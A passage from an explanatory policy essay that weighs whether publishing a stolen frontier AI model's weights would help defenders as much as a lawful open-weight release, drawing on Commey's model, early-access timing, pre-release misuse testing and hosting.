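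But Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 lawfully. A hospital, bank or software company that defended itself with a stolen model would be taking a legal risk that a criminal wouldn't care about. If only 20% of defenders were willing to use one, the average gain across all defenders at one year would fall from 50 points to about 10, while sophisticated adversaries would still gain 39. At these rates, about 78% of defenders would have to be willing for the two gains to be equal. The argument that openness helps defenders may therefore hold for lawful releases but not for stolen models.

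The developer could reduce this disadvantage. Once attackers have the model, the developer has less reason to withhold the model's most sensitive abilities from security teams, so it could offer them a hosted version that refuses less. The teams would then not need to rent chips or break the law, but the developer would have to verify their identities quickly.

Defenders also have to turn access to a model into protection. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, thought that models able to find software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. A patch doesn't protect a system until it is tested and installed, which can happen quickly for a web browser that updates itself but may take years for old hospital equipment.

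In Commey's model, the number of defenders matters only if the extra ones contribute something new. A thousand volunteers who each look after a different program can fix flaws that one large security company would miss. If they all run the same model on the same popular program, most of them add very little.

Others doubt that defenders would benefit more than attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. In its reply to the July letter, Anthropic wrote that broad access might well help attackers more, and gave biology as an example. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Giving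 everyone the model would do little to shorten that time, because much of it goes to testing, manufacturing and distribution.

The defensive argument is strongest when a dangerous adversary already has the model. Commey considers a state that has obtained a substitute, possibly by theft. Withholding the model from everyone else no longer deprives that state of anything and may leave defenders with worse tools. A developer that discovers a secret theft by a hostile state therefore has a good reason to give more defenders access. This doesn't show that publication by the thief would be beneficial, because the opportunists would get the model too.

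### What a lawful release provides

A developer that plans a release can let selected defenders use the model first, so that they can look for flaws and fix them. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical one finishes before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders get protection in place, and λ is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. With Commey's baseline values of 2.5 and 0.95, three months of early access give a 42% chance and a full year gives 70%. If a thief publishes without warning, τ is zero and so is the chance. An extortionist's one-week deadline would give about 5%, and even that is too high, because the thief already has the model.

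Many lawful releases give the public little warning either. In three of the five that Commey examined, the weights went online on the day of the announcement. Kimi K3's weights followed after 11 days, and those of the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, after 264 days. A developer planning a lawful release, however, can choose to wait if its tests go badly.

Those tests can include deliberate attempts to make the model dangerous. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it checked the effects of retraining them for harmful purposes. Zhang reports that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that several other open-weight models did about as well. A company that never intended to release its weights may have tested the model mainly with its filters on.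 If someone stole and published that model, it might be that nobody knew what it could do without the filters.

A developer can also prepare the model itself for release. Anthropic mentions research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that may make open-weight models safer. The developer of a closed model might see no need for such methods, because it expects to control access. Anthropic also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, but a thief would ignore that rule.

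People also need instructions to use a model well. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and in long conversations the user's software has to send this reasoning back to the model with each new message. Someone who didn't know that might get poor results and blame the model. Users of a stolen copy of a closed model could learn some of what they needed from the documentation for its hosted service, but not how to run the model on their own machines.

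Companies can also prepare software in advance for a lawful release. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3's new architecture broke most of the usual assumptions in programs that run large models, and that LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have its own software ready on launch day. Nvidia could hardly do that openly for a stolen model. Volunteers could adapt the software instead, and if the model were published, everyone could use each person's fixes. A thief who kept the model secret would have to solve every problem without their help.

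Lawful hosting may be the biggest difference for people without technical skills. Anyone with a payment card can use K3 through a company that runs it. If somebody published a stolen model of the same size, most of those companies would refuse to host it, and a cloud provider that found a customer running it would probably shut down the server. An opportunist would have to run a server unnoticed or pay a criminal host. Criminals already rent out ransomware to people who couldn't write it, so such hosts would probably appear, but they would reach fewer people and could disappear with their customers' money.

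In Commey's model, the policy closest to a published theft is immediate release with minimal restrictions. At the baseline values, it does worse than the other three policies, which are keeping the AI model closed, releasing it with safeguards and giving selected defenders early access. It came first in 6.8% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey tried. That share depends on the ranges Commey chose, and ran from 0.5% with narrower ranges to 10.6% with wider ones. A published theft would probably do even worse, because Commey assumes that every defender may lawfully use the released weights.
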